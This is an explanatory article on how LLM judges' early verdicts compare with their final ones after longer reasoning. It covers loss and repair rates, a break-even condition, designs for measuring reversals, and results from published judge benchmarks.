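# When Reasoning AI Judges Abandon Correct Verdicts

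## What is a verdict reversal, and when do reversals make a judge less accurate?

A verdict reversal happens when a language model judging another model's output reaches one verdict early in its reasoning and a different one by the end. The verdict might be whether a maths solution is correct, or which of two responses is better. Some reversals fix a mistake, but others discard a correct verdict, and a judge that discards too many becomes less accurate by reasoning longer. The fraction of correct verdicts it can discard without losing accuracy falls steeply as its early verdicts become more accurate.

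### What judges do

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write far more than people can check. Having one model grade another is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They used model judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and a simple program has no answer key for grading responses to a request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii". They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

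Besides ranking models, a judge can supply the reward signal for training a model, or pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, *JudgeBench*, 2024). Judges now also grade AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 labeled agents' attempts at tasks SUCCESS or FAILURE.

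Zheng and colleagues described three formats for judging. In pairwise judging, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer judging, it sees one answer and gives it a score or a verdict. In reference-based judging, it also receives a correct solution, which can be added to either of the other formats. Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer judging avoids this, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores tend to drift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging is the main format for collecting preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while single-answer judging matters for tasks that need an absolute standard, such as grading students' work against a rubric.

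A judge can make far fewer errors when it is given a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials without a reference solution, and in 3 with one. They also show an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved when asked directly but misjudged when shown other models' answers. A judge may therefore be able to work out the right answer but not use it when judging.

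Studies in this field often use two test sets, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of responses to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is objectively correct and the other contains subtle errors. RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) consists of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a better and a worse response, so guessing scores 50%.

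### How much a judge reasons

Most current models write out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace's length is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's guide, its reasoning models usually write a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens per problem. OpenAI bills customers for these tokens but does not show them the text.

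Developers offer two kinds of control over the length. One is a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may spend on reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide to its 2025 models, warns that Claude may not use the whole budget. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a budget for Qwen3, a family of models that can run with or without reasoning. When the trace reaches the limit, the system stops it and inserts a sentence saying, in effect, that time is short and the model must now give its solution. The Qwen team did not separately train the ability to answer from an unfinished trace, which emerged once the model had learned both to reason and to answer directly. A forced answer is one that a researcher obtains by cutting off the trace in this way.

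Reasoning effort is the looser control. The user picks a level such as low, medium or high, and the model decides how much reasoning each request needs. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls effort "soft guidance". At the low level, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at the maximum level it always reasons, with no limit on depth. Two judgments at the same effort level can therefore involve very different amounts of reasoning, and a low-effort verdict may still involve some.

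With the newest models, users can often control reasoning only through the effort setting. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the models that don't let users set a fixed budget or switch reasoning off, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept an effort level of "none". This gives outside researchers fewer ways to get an early verdict from these models.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a question, a reference and a student's solution and returns a verdict under a given token budget, either 10 or 8,192 tokens. One model run at both budgets therefore counts as two judges, and we can think of reversals as the items on which the two disagree when given the same set.

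### The four outcomes for one item

In an invented example, a shop takes 25% off an $80 coat and then adds 10% tax. A student correctly calculates the price as 80 × 0.75 × 1.10 = $66. A judge that has to answer immediately gives the verdict "correct". When the same judge reasons first, it mistakenly adds −25% and +10% to get −15%, calculates a price of $68, and gives the verdict "incorrect". This change from a right verdict to a wrong one is a harmful reversal.

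Now suppose another student reaches $68 by the same shortcut, and the judge's early verdict is again "correct", which this time is wrong. If the judge then multiplies the steps, gets $66 and switches to "incorrect", it has made a corrective reversal. If it makes the same mistake as the student, its verdict stays wrong.

| | Final verdict right | Final verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early verdict right | correct throughout | harmful reversal |
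| Early verdict wrong | corrective reversal | wrong throughout |

The table tracks whether the judge's verdict was right, not whether the student's solution was, so a verdict of "incorrect" on the $68 solution counts as correct. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Comparing an answer's quality with a judge's opinion of it gives false-positive and false-negative rates, not a count of reversals. Counting reversals requires scoring the same thing twice, on the same items and by the same rule.

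When a judge has only two possible verdicts, changing a wrong one always corrects it. A solver, meaning a model that answers the problem itself, can replace one wrong answer with another, such as $68 with $70. Studies of solvers therefore need an extra count, and *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) measures how often answers change at all separately from how often they change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

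Some judges have more than two possible verdicts. Zheng and colleagues allow ties. Laddha and colleagues have a third category, "Undefined", for output from which their software cannot extract a verdict. RewardBench 2 includes a format in which the judge picks the best of four responses, so a judge can switch from one wrong choice to another.

Even JudgeBench has a version of this problem. Because judges tend to favour a position, Tan and colleagues run each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and mark the item wrong if the two runs disagree. A judge can therefore go from giving inconsistent verdicts to preferring the bad response both times, and the item is marked wrong in either case. A right item becomes wrong if the verdict changes in only one of the two runs.

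### When reversals cost accuracy

Three quantities determine the effect on accuracy. Call the early accuracy *a*. The loss rate *h* is the share of correct early verdicts that end wrong, and the repair rate *r* is the share of wrong early verdicts that end correct. Out of *N* items the judge starts with *aN* correct verdicts and loses *ahN* of them. It starts with (1 − *a*)*N* wrong verdicts and repairs (1 − *a*)*rN*. Items whose verdict is right both times or wrong both times contribute nothing, so

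change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

This is bookkeeping and holds for any judge on any set of items. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even condition:

*r*/*h* = *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that an early verdict was correct. A judge that starts at 75% accuracy needs a repair rate three times its loss rate to stay at 75%. At 90% it needs nine times, and at 95% nineteen times. Reitich notes that at 95%, any loss rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, guarantees a net loss of accuracy, because the repair rate cannot exceed 100%.

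A judge that evaluates 1,000 items might have a loss rate of 4% and a repair rate of 30%. These rates look favorable because the judge is over seven times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to change a right one to a wrong one.

| Early accuracy | Correct throughout | Harmful reversals | Corrective reversals | Wrong throughout | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 864 | 36 | 30 | 70 | 89.4% |
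| 60% | 576 | 24 | 120 | 280 | 69.6% |

When early accuracy is 90%, extra reasoning makes the judge slightly less accurate, because it reverses 36 of the 900 correct verdicts (4%) and fixes only 30 of the 100 wrong ones (30%). At 60%, the same two rates raise accuracy by almost ten points. Extra reasoning helps only when early accuracy is below *r*/(*r* + *h*), which here is 30/34, or about 88%. The same rates can therefore raise accuracy on hard items and lower it on easy ones.

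Other authors use the same algebra with different names for the two rates. Reitich calls them correction and corruption. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divides solvers' self-correction the same way, into a "Confidence Level" equal to 1 − *h* and a "Critique Score" equal to *r*. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses "HarmRate" and "RecoveryRate" and reports real counts.

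Zhang's counts are for models solving problems, not judging answers. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer with no new information. On yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers and lost 159 of its 2,921 correct ones. On school maths problems, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers and lost 44 of its 230 correct ones. Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model lost 19.1% of its correct answers, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points because it started at 17% and had few correct answers to lose. The larger model lost only 5.4% of its correct answers, but it started at 89%, so its losses outnumbered its corrections and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

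*Refining Over Resampling* reports its flip rates as shares of all answers, whereas Zhang's HarmRate is a share of the answers that started right and RecoveryRate is a share of those that started wrong. These two kinds of rate can't be compared directly, because they can differ by a factor of ten. In the 90% row above, for example, the judge repairs 30% of its early errors, but those repairs make up only 3% of all items.

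Most published evaluations report only accuracy before and after revision, not either kind of rate. The change in accuracy shows the difference between repairs and losses, but not how many of each there were. In one run that Zhang checked record by record, the solver Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 31 correct maths answers and repaired 27 wrong ones, but its total number of correct answers fell only from 1,220 to 1,216.

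The ambiguity is larger for judges that improve a lot. On JudgeBench, Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured GPT-5.6 at 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it. Here, the verdicts without reasoning count as the early ones. If the judge reversed no correct verdicts, it must have fixed about 56% of its early errors. If it fixed every error, it must also have reversed about 8% of its correct verdicts. Reasoning clearly helped this judge overall, but the published scores are consistent with it losing anywhere from none to a few dozen correct verdicts.

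If a judge has exactly two possible verdicts, every changed verdict is either a harmful or a corrective reversal, so the number of changes and the change in accuracy are enough to calculate how many of each occurred. In the 90% example, 66 verdicts change and the number of correct verdicts falls by 6, so 36 reversals must be harmful and 30 corrective. A study that already reports accuracy before and after would therefore need to add only the rate of disagreement between early and final verdicts. This calculation doesn't work for most solvers, because some of their changes go from one wrong answer to another.

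The 1,000-item example holds *h* and *r* fixed while the early accuracy varies, but in real judges these rates probably change too. On a hard item, a correct early verdict may be little better than a lucky guess, so the judge may be more likely to abandon it. Some reversals may also be just chance variation between two runs. Reitich lets the rates vary with the depth of an arithmetic problem and finds that rates pooled over all depths can give poor predictions when the mix of problems changes.

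Pooling results can also hide losses. If we combine the two rows of the table into one benchmark of 2,000 items, accuracy rises from 75% to 79.5% with more reasoning. An evaluator who saw only that total would recommend more reasoning for all items, including the half where it lowers accuracy.

Real judges show signs of such a split. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, but in safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Constant rates of loss and repair could produce this pattern if the judges were already more accurate on the safety and knowledge items. But the rates may also differ. The paper reports some cases in which reasoning led the judge to weigh irrelevant considerations, which would raise the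 loss rate on those items. Distinguishing the two explanations requires item-by-item counts.

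## How can a judge's early verdict be compared with its final one?

Researchers can get an early and a final verdict from the same judge in at least six ways. One is to cut a reasoning trace partway through and force a verdict at the cut, and only this method follows a single line of reasoning. The others involve comparing separate runs, asking the judge a second question, or reading signals inside the model. These methods can still show that reasoning makes a judge more or less accurate, but a difference between two verdicts may come from a changed prompt or a different random sample.

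| Design | What stays fixed | What else changes | Can it show one trace switching verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs with short and long budgets | Model, items, usually the prompt | The whole trace, which the model writes afresh | No, unless both runs share a random seed |
| Thinking off and on | Model, items, question | The whole trace, often the prompt's format | No |
| Different effort settings | Model, items, question | The whole trace, sometimes an instruction in the prompt | No |
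| Cutting one trace at several points | Model, item, prompt, all text before the cut | The text that ends the reasoning and demands a verdict | Yes |
| Reconsideration in a new turn | Model, item, first verdict | A new request, with the first verdict in view | No |
| Verdict probabilities or activations | Model, item, all text before the reading | Nothing in the text | Only at several points along one trace |

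### Comparing separate runs

The simplest method, which Laddha and colleagues used, is to run the judge twice on each item, once with a small thinking budget and once with a large one. The long run starts from scratch, and because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, it may not repeat the short run's reasoning. If the short run ends in "correct" and the long run in "incorrect", the long run may never have reached the verdict "correct".

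Fixing the random seed can make a judge's early verdict comparable with its final one. *ThinkJev* (2026), a paper on models that choose among fixed options, explains that the same sampler with the same seed produces the same opening tokens whatever the token budget, so a run that stops at 512 tokens matches the first 512 tokens of a longer run. This works only if the model doesn't know its budget, because a judge that expects to answer in ten tokens will probably begin differently. It's also hard to do with commercial services. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of judges that check claims against evidence, warns that these services don't reproduce outputs exactly even with randomness set to zero.

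Turning thinking off and on, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did with Qwen3 judges, can change the prompt as well as the reasoning. In *S1Arena-MM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using 51,060 questions about images, video and audio. Just under a tenth are judging tasks, such as deciding whether a generated video matches its prompt, so the results mostly describe models solving problems rather than judging.

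The team turned thinking on in 13 models but gave them an empty thought, so they answered without writing any reasoning. For the Qwen3.5 models, the resulting prompt is identical to the one with thinking off. For Qwen3.8-27B, it adds a line that sets the reasoning effort, and for Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, it adds a flag that turns thinking on. The models with these additions were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with an empty thought than with thinking off.

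On 1,000 questions, that would be a net loss of 20 to 64 correct answers before the model has written any reasoning. A study that used thinking-off verdicts as its early verdicts would count any of these losses that remained in the final verdicts as harmful reversals, and would wrongly attribute them to the reasoning. It would also underestimate how much reasoning helps. Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.8% on images with thinking off and 70.6% with thinking on, a gain of 5.8 points. But it scored at most 62.8% with an empty thought, so the reasoning must have added at least 7.8 points.

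Effort settings can have the same problem, since in Qwen3.8-27B the setting is a line in the prompt. They also control the amount of reasoning only loosely, so researchers should record how many reasoning tokens each verdict took.

With enough runs, all three comparisons can show whether a higher setting makes the judge more accurate and on which kinds of items, but they can't show that the judge held a correct verdict and then gave it up.

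### Cutting one trace at several points

Lin and colleagues also followed single traces. Each model wrote one thought per question, up to 2,048 tokens, without knowing its budget. The researchers then cut the thought after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They took these budgets from the text benchmark in *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). At each cut, they added the marker that normally ends a thought and read the probability of every answer option. If a thought had ended before the cut, they used all of it. The readings for a question therefore differ only in how much of the thought precedes them.

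Suppose a researcher does this with a judge of the $66 coat solution, and the forced verdict is "correct" at 0, 128 and 256 tokens but "incorrect" from 512 tokens onward. The harmful reversal then lies between tokens 256 and 512, so the researcher can read that passage to find the step where the judge added the two percentages.

The main doubt about this design is whether a forced answer reflects anything the model had already decided. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested this on models solving maths problems in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace so far and let the original continue unchanged. In the copy, they ended the reasoning and added the opening of a final answer for the model to complete.

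For the test, the researchers took 160 cut traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ended the reasoning as before but left out the forcing text, and let the model write up to 220 more tokens. In 69.4% of cases, the model didn't give an answer in the boxed format the prompt had asked for, and tended to resume reasoning instead. That left 49 traces with an answer from both methods. The two answers were both correct or both wrong in 42 of these traces (85.7%), and identical in 40 (81.6%).

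Most of the cut traces had no voluntary answer to compare with the forced one. A forced answer shows what the model produces when it has to stop, which may not be a conclusion it had already reached. The 14% disagreement is also large compared with the effect researchers want to measure, since only about 3% of traces in this study lost a correct answer by the end. Sampling the forced answer's tokens instead of always taking the most probable one changed accuracy by only 0.7 points.

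Forced answers can also depend heavily on what comes last in the trace. When the researchers planted a sentence announcing a wrong answer, most answers forced right after it were wrong. But when the model continued reasoning from that sentence, nearly all of the traces still ended with the correct answer.

Correct early verdicts from a judge are also more likely to include lucky guesses than correct early answers from a solver. A judge with two possible verdicts can always give one when forced, and guessing will be right half the time on a balanced set of items, whereas a solver can rarely guess the answer to a maths problem. A judge that changes a lucky guess has not abandoned a conclusion that its reasoning supported.

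Cutting a model's thinking very early can itself cause errors. DiffusionGemma was over 13 points less accurate with its thinking cut at 128 tokens than with thinking off, on both images and video. The change of prompt explains at most 6.4 of those points, so the unfinished thinking itself made this model less accurate. A study that took its early verdicts only from the 128-token cut would find many corrective reversals that only undo errors the cut caused.

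The spacing of the cuts also affects how many losses are counted. Zhou and colleagues count a trace as a loss when its answer is correct at any cut in the first 2,048 tokens and wrong at the end. Under this rule, extra cuts can add losses but never remove them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they found 9 losses with cuts every 512 tokens but only 3 with cuts every 1,024. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the count fell only from 10 to 9. Rates from studies with different spacing are therefore not directly comparable.

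Cutting a trace also requires access to its text and a way to make the model answer from only part of it. This usually means using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

### Asking the judge again

A researcher can also let the judge finish and then ask it to reconsider in a new turn. The item and the first verdict stay in the conversation, but the request may suggest that the first verdict was wrong. A switch therefore shows how the judge responds to being questioned, but not whether it would have switched if its original reasoning had continued. Zhang's counts of lost and repaired answers come from a similar design with solvers.

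The judges in Xu's study decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. They often answered "supports" or "refutes" when the right label was "conflicting". To remove the influence of the first verdict, Xu then showed each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without that verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each.

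GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases it had misjudged in this way, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When they had correctly chosen "supports" or "refutes", they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Two other judges failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so it is still unclear whether they can identify the conflict in cases they misjudged.

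The two judges could evidently find the conflict when a question pointed them to it. As Xu acknowledges, this doesn't show that they had detected it while producing the original verdict, so it isn't evidence that they reached a correct verdict early on.

Another of Xu's tests comes closer: the judges first listed the evidence on each side, then gave a verdict with the list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose a direction on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of these it had already listed evidence for the other side. These aren't reversals, because the model had only listed evidence and not given an earlier verdict, but it did note the relevant evidence before making the error in the same exchange.

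### Reading probabilities and activations

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When a judge is about to write its verdict, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" to see how close the decision is. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) measured a model's preference with thinking off, before it had written any reasoning. They started the model's reply for it and compared the probabilities of the option numbers that could come next. Qwen3.5-4B got 81.4% of 231 decision questions right this way, the same score as when it wrote out its answers. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 6 points on average, so the probabilities were reasonably informative.

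Reading the verdict's probabilities can be useless after the judge has reasoned in text. Xu had gpt-oss-120b write its reasoning before its verdict, then checked whether "conflicting" had been a close runner-up. Because the reasoning had already stated the conclusion, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 99.998% across 279 responses. In the 57 cases where the judge wrongly chose a direction, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most probable tokens.

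Xu had earlier tried asking for a single letter as the verdict, but that failed because the most probable alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and word fragments, not the other verdicts.

Near-certainty at the end is therefore not evidence that the judge was certain earlier. Reading the probabilities at each cut can avoid this problem, at least until a conclusion appears in the trace. It also shows the size of each change, whereas a simple count of reversals treats a fall in the probability of "correct" from 95% to 5% the same as a fall from 51% to 49%.

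Researchers may still need to adjust these probabilities before comparing them across cuts, and *ThinkJev* rescales them separately at each cut. In S1Arena-MM, thinking raised accuracy on images for all 13 models but worsened the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, for 10 of them. This could be because reasoning left the models overconfident.

A judge's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, can contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict human preferences from judges' activations. They tested 50 judges on pairs of responses where the one that looks better is worse. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the responses, while the probes'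 predictions agreed 84.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

The benefit was much smaller on JudgeBench, where the best probe scored 54.8%, compared with 54.5% for the order-averaged verdicts. Probes also need human labels for training, and a probe's success doesn't prove that the judge used the information the probe detects. Mukherjee and Sitaram say they don't claim that it did.

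"Early" also means something different in their study, which tracks the network's layers rather than progress through a reasoning trace. The model passes through these layers for every token. Editing activations a little over halfway through the layers could already flip the verdict, but the verdict became readable only near the last layers. Both results come from the single point where the judge gives its verdict, so they can't reveal a correct verdict from 500 tokens earlier.

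Researchers can instead apply probes along a trace, as Zhou and colleagues did with solvers. They trained one probe to predict whether an answer forced now would be correct, and another to predict whether the final answer would be. The second probe can't detect a loss by itself. For example, two traces might each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Continuing lowers accuracy in the first trace and raises it in the second, but a perfect forecast of the final answer would be 50% for both. Detecting the difference also requires the first probe, which inherits the flaws of forced answers because it is trained on them.

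### A recommended protocol

For a judge whose traces are accessible, the most informative study would cut each trace at several points, read the verdict probabilities at each cut, and repeat the whole procedure on every item:

1. **Use the same items and the same prompt throughout.** Keep thinking on, and take the earliest verdict from an empty thought. If thinking off is of interest, report it as a separate condition. Keep the model version and the service that runs it the same, since Xu found that error rates depend on the service.
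2. **Choose several cut points in advance**, such as 0, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Picking the most accurate cut afterwards would exaggerate the losses.
3. **Force a verdict at the end of the trace too**, with the same closing text. Otherwise, part of the difference between early and final verdicts may come from the forcing. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, do this for solvers and report the models' own final answers separately.
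4. **Repeat the runs at every budget**, so that chance reversals can be told apart from consistent ones. Guan and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question and 16 answers at every cut. When a verdict is a single token, reading its probability can replace the repeated answers, but not the repeated traces.
5. **Report the full four-outcome table for each cut point**, as counts. Include traces that finished before the cut, and state how many verdicts were missing and how many traces hit the token limit. In S1Arena-MM, up to 39% of thoughts on video reached the 2,048-token limit, so the last reading for these was not a finished verdict.

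A judge would write 5,600 traces if it judged JudgeBench's 350 pairs in both orders, with eight traces per order. Five cuts plus the end of each trace would give 33,600 readings. Writing the traces would take most of the computation, because the system can keep the processed text in memory and reuse it for each reading, as *ThinkJev* does. For a given cut, each trace supplies one early and one final verdict, so it falls into exactly one cell of that cut's table.

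For closed models that offer only effort settings, researchers can still run every item several times at each setting and report the same table. The "harmful reversals" in that table would then be disagreements between separate runs, so researchers would need to compare them with the disagreements between two runs at the same setting.

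## How often do judges abandon correct verdicts when they reason longer?

Only two item-by-item counts allow an estimate, and in both, Gemini judges lost about 3% of their correct verdicts when they reasoned more. Together these counts contain 12 lost verdicts. Comparisons of overall accuracy cover far more items but give only a range for the loss rate. Some small judges lost at least 10%, or even at least 17%, of their correct verdicts on particular test sets. On other sets, a judge lost at most 8% and became much more accurate.

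### Thirteen small judges at two budgets

Laddha and colleagues ran the largest comparison of short and long verdicts. They tested 16 judges from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The judges graded answers from eight test sets: three in mathematics (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH), two in science (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and three in what the paper calls general reasoning (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA). Two "student" models, one strong and one weaker, each answered all 32,412 questions, so each judge gave 64,824 verdicts at each budget. A program checked the students' answers against the answer key.

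The judges also received the correct answer, so they didn't have to solve the problems. They only had to decide whether the student's final answer matched it, for example whether "1/2" is the same as "0.5". There is little to discover by reasoning longer about a task like this.

The judge replied with one word when it had a budget of 10 tokens, and explained its reasoning before giving a verdict when it had 8,192. The main text mentions an instruction to look only at the final answer when it describes the short prompt, but the appendix shows it in both prompts, so it can't explain the difference between them. For the Qwen3 judges, the larger budget also turned on thinking mode and made the choice of tokens partly random. The other judges always chose the most probable token. Three of the 16 models always think before answering and can't reach a verdict within 10 tokens, so only 13 judges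 have verdicts at both budgets.

The table lists them in order of accuracy with 10 tokens. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy with 8,192 tokens, as a simple average over the three maths sets and another over the three general sets.

| Judge | 10 tokens, all sets | 8,192 tokens, all sets | Change in maths | Change in general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | +29.0 | +16.2 |
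| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | +11.1 | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.92% | 79.91% | +10.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | −1.5 | +21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.65% | 76.89% | −8.5 | +7.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.76% | 81.77% | +3.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | −2.2 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | −2.6 | +11.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.22% | 87.61% | −0.5 | −0.7 |
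| Qwen3-8B | 88.96% | 87.43% | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −2.6 | +0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 89.55% | 87.17% | −2.6 | −0.7 |

Short verdicts were more accurate in maths for 8 of the 13 judges, and reasoning was more accurate on general tasks for 8 of the 13. Laddha and colleagues think this is because a maths answer is easy to check against a key, so deliberation adds little, while a question about what a pronoun refers to is harder to settle in ten tokens.

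The judges' starting accuracy explains much of the same pattern. All eight judges that lost accuracy in maths had started above 94%, and all five that gained had started below 90%. On general tasks, the six judges that started below 75% all gained accuracy, while five of the seven that started higher lost it. The break-even condition predicts this, because a judge that starts at 94% needs a repair rate almost 16 times its loss rate to stay level. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, started at 95.9% in maths and lost 1.5 points, but started at 58.7% on general tasks and gained 21.8 points. The same loss and repair rates could have produced both results.

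Starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. On WinoGrande, a set of questions about what an ambiguous word refers to, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91.55% to 75.49%. This was the largest fall for any judge on any of the eight sets, and it happened on a general task. Qwen3-8B started slightly higher on the same set, at 93.84%, and rose to 94.32%. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.43% to 94.55%, the largest gain on WinoGrande.

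Laddha and colleagues summarize the advantage of short verdicts in maths as 2–7% per test set for the judges that benefit. Their appendix, which covers eight judges on three maths sets, shows a wider spread. The advantage is between 2 and 7 points in only ten of the 24 comparisons. In another twelve, it is smaller or reasoning is slightly better. The two remaining advantages are much larger, and both are for Qwen2.5-3B, which fell with reasoning from 96.01% to 85.50% on GSM-Plus and from 91.29% to 79.52% on MATH. Almost all of its replies contained a readable verdict at both budgets, so missing verdicts can't explain the falls.

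Many of the losses come from GSM-Plus, a set of altered versions of the school math problems in GSM8K. It contains a third of the questions and accounts for 91% of Phi-4's overall fall from 89.55% to 87.17%. On the other seven sets combined, Phi-4 lost only 0.3 points.

### What accuracy scores can reveal about reversals

None of these figures count reversals directly, but they do limit how many there can be. Suppose accuracy goes from *a* with the short budget to *b* with the long one, and let *H* be the share of all items with a harmful reversal. Every such item had a correct early verdict, so *H* can't exceed *a*. Every such item also has a wrong final verdict, so *H* can't exceed 1 − *b*. If accuracy fell, there must be at least enough harmful reversals to account for the fall. Therefore

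max(0, *a* − *b*) ≤ *H* ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *b*)

Dividing these limits by *a* gives limits on the loss rate.

| Judge and test set | Accuracy, short to long | Harmful reversals, share of all items | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, all sets | 89.55% to 87.17% | 2.38% to 12.83% | 2.7% to 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM-Plus | 96.01% to 85.50% | 10.51% to 14.50% | 10.9% to 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WinoGrande | 91.55% to 75.49% | 16.06% to 24.51% | 17.5% to 26.8% |
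| Qwen3-4B, WinoGrande | 71.43% to 94.55% | 0% to 5.45% | 0% to 7.6% |

Only 3.99% of Qwen2.5-3B's short verdicts on GSM-Plus were wrong, so the range is narrow because repairs can't have hidden many losses. At least 2,200 of its roughly 20,300 correct verdicts became wrong. The range is also narrow for Qwen3-4B on WinoGrande, because few of its final verdicts were wrong. This judge must have repaired at least 81% of its early errors.

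Phi-4's range is much wider, from about 1,500 to 8,300 harmful reversals in 64,824 verdicts. The higher figure would mean that it also corrected all of its early errors.

The true figure is probably well below that upper limit. Half of the limit comes from HellaSwag, where the program marked 20.8% of Phi-4's final verdicts as wrong. With 8,192 tokens, six judges from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on this set. The judges only needed to compare the student's choice with the correct option, which they were given, so they shouldn't have needed the common sense that Laddha and colleagues say makes HellaSwag hard. Scores this similar suggest that the judges disagreed with the program on mostly the same items, perhaps because the program misread some of the students' answers. In that case, most of these verdicts would count as wrong at both budgets and so wouldn't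 be reversals.

Results for separate test sets can raise the lower limit on harmful reversals. Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 87.56% to 87.81%, which could have happened without any harmful reversals. But its accuracy fell on each of the three maths sets, which requires at least 1,420 harmful reversals, or 2.2% of all its verdicts. Gains on the other five sets offset these losses in the overall figure.

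### Choosing between two responses

The Qwen3 judges that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without reasoning had no reference answer and had to work out for themselves which of two responses was right, which may be one reason why reasoning helped them most in maths. Averaged over the evaluation data, reasoning raised accuracy for all three sizes of model:

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Harmful reversals, share of all items |
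|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.04% | 78.35% | 0% to 21.65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.96% | 86.50% | 0% to 13.50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.20% | 87.86% | 0% to 12.14% |

These limits are too loose to be very useful. Zhang and colleagues also charted how often the two modes agreed on each benchmark. Where the modes disagree, picking the right one for each item would give higher accuracy than using either mode throughout. They report that this possible gain shrinks as the models get larger, because larger judges are already more accurate without reasoning.

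The main experiment gives indirect evidence that reasoning turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. It used a router, a small network trained to decide for each item whether to use the verdict with reasoning or the one without. The router can be more accurate than a judge that always reasons only if, on some items, the verdict without reasoning is correct and the one with reasoning is wrong. For the Qwen3 judges, the router was often more accurate than always reasoning on data similar to its training data, and it used about half the compute.

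Zhang and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model built on the same base. The reasoning model scored 79.93% and a router that chose between the two scored 80.87%, so on at least 0.94% of items the reasoning model was wrong and Llama-3.1-8B was right. This is weaker evidence about reversals, because the two verdicts come from related models with different training rather than from a single judge.

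This study compares a little reasoning with a lot, because the prompt for the non-reasoning mode asked for a short explanation before the verdict. Both modes picked tokens partly at random, so some of their disagreements may be due to chance.

### Scoring without a written explanation

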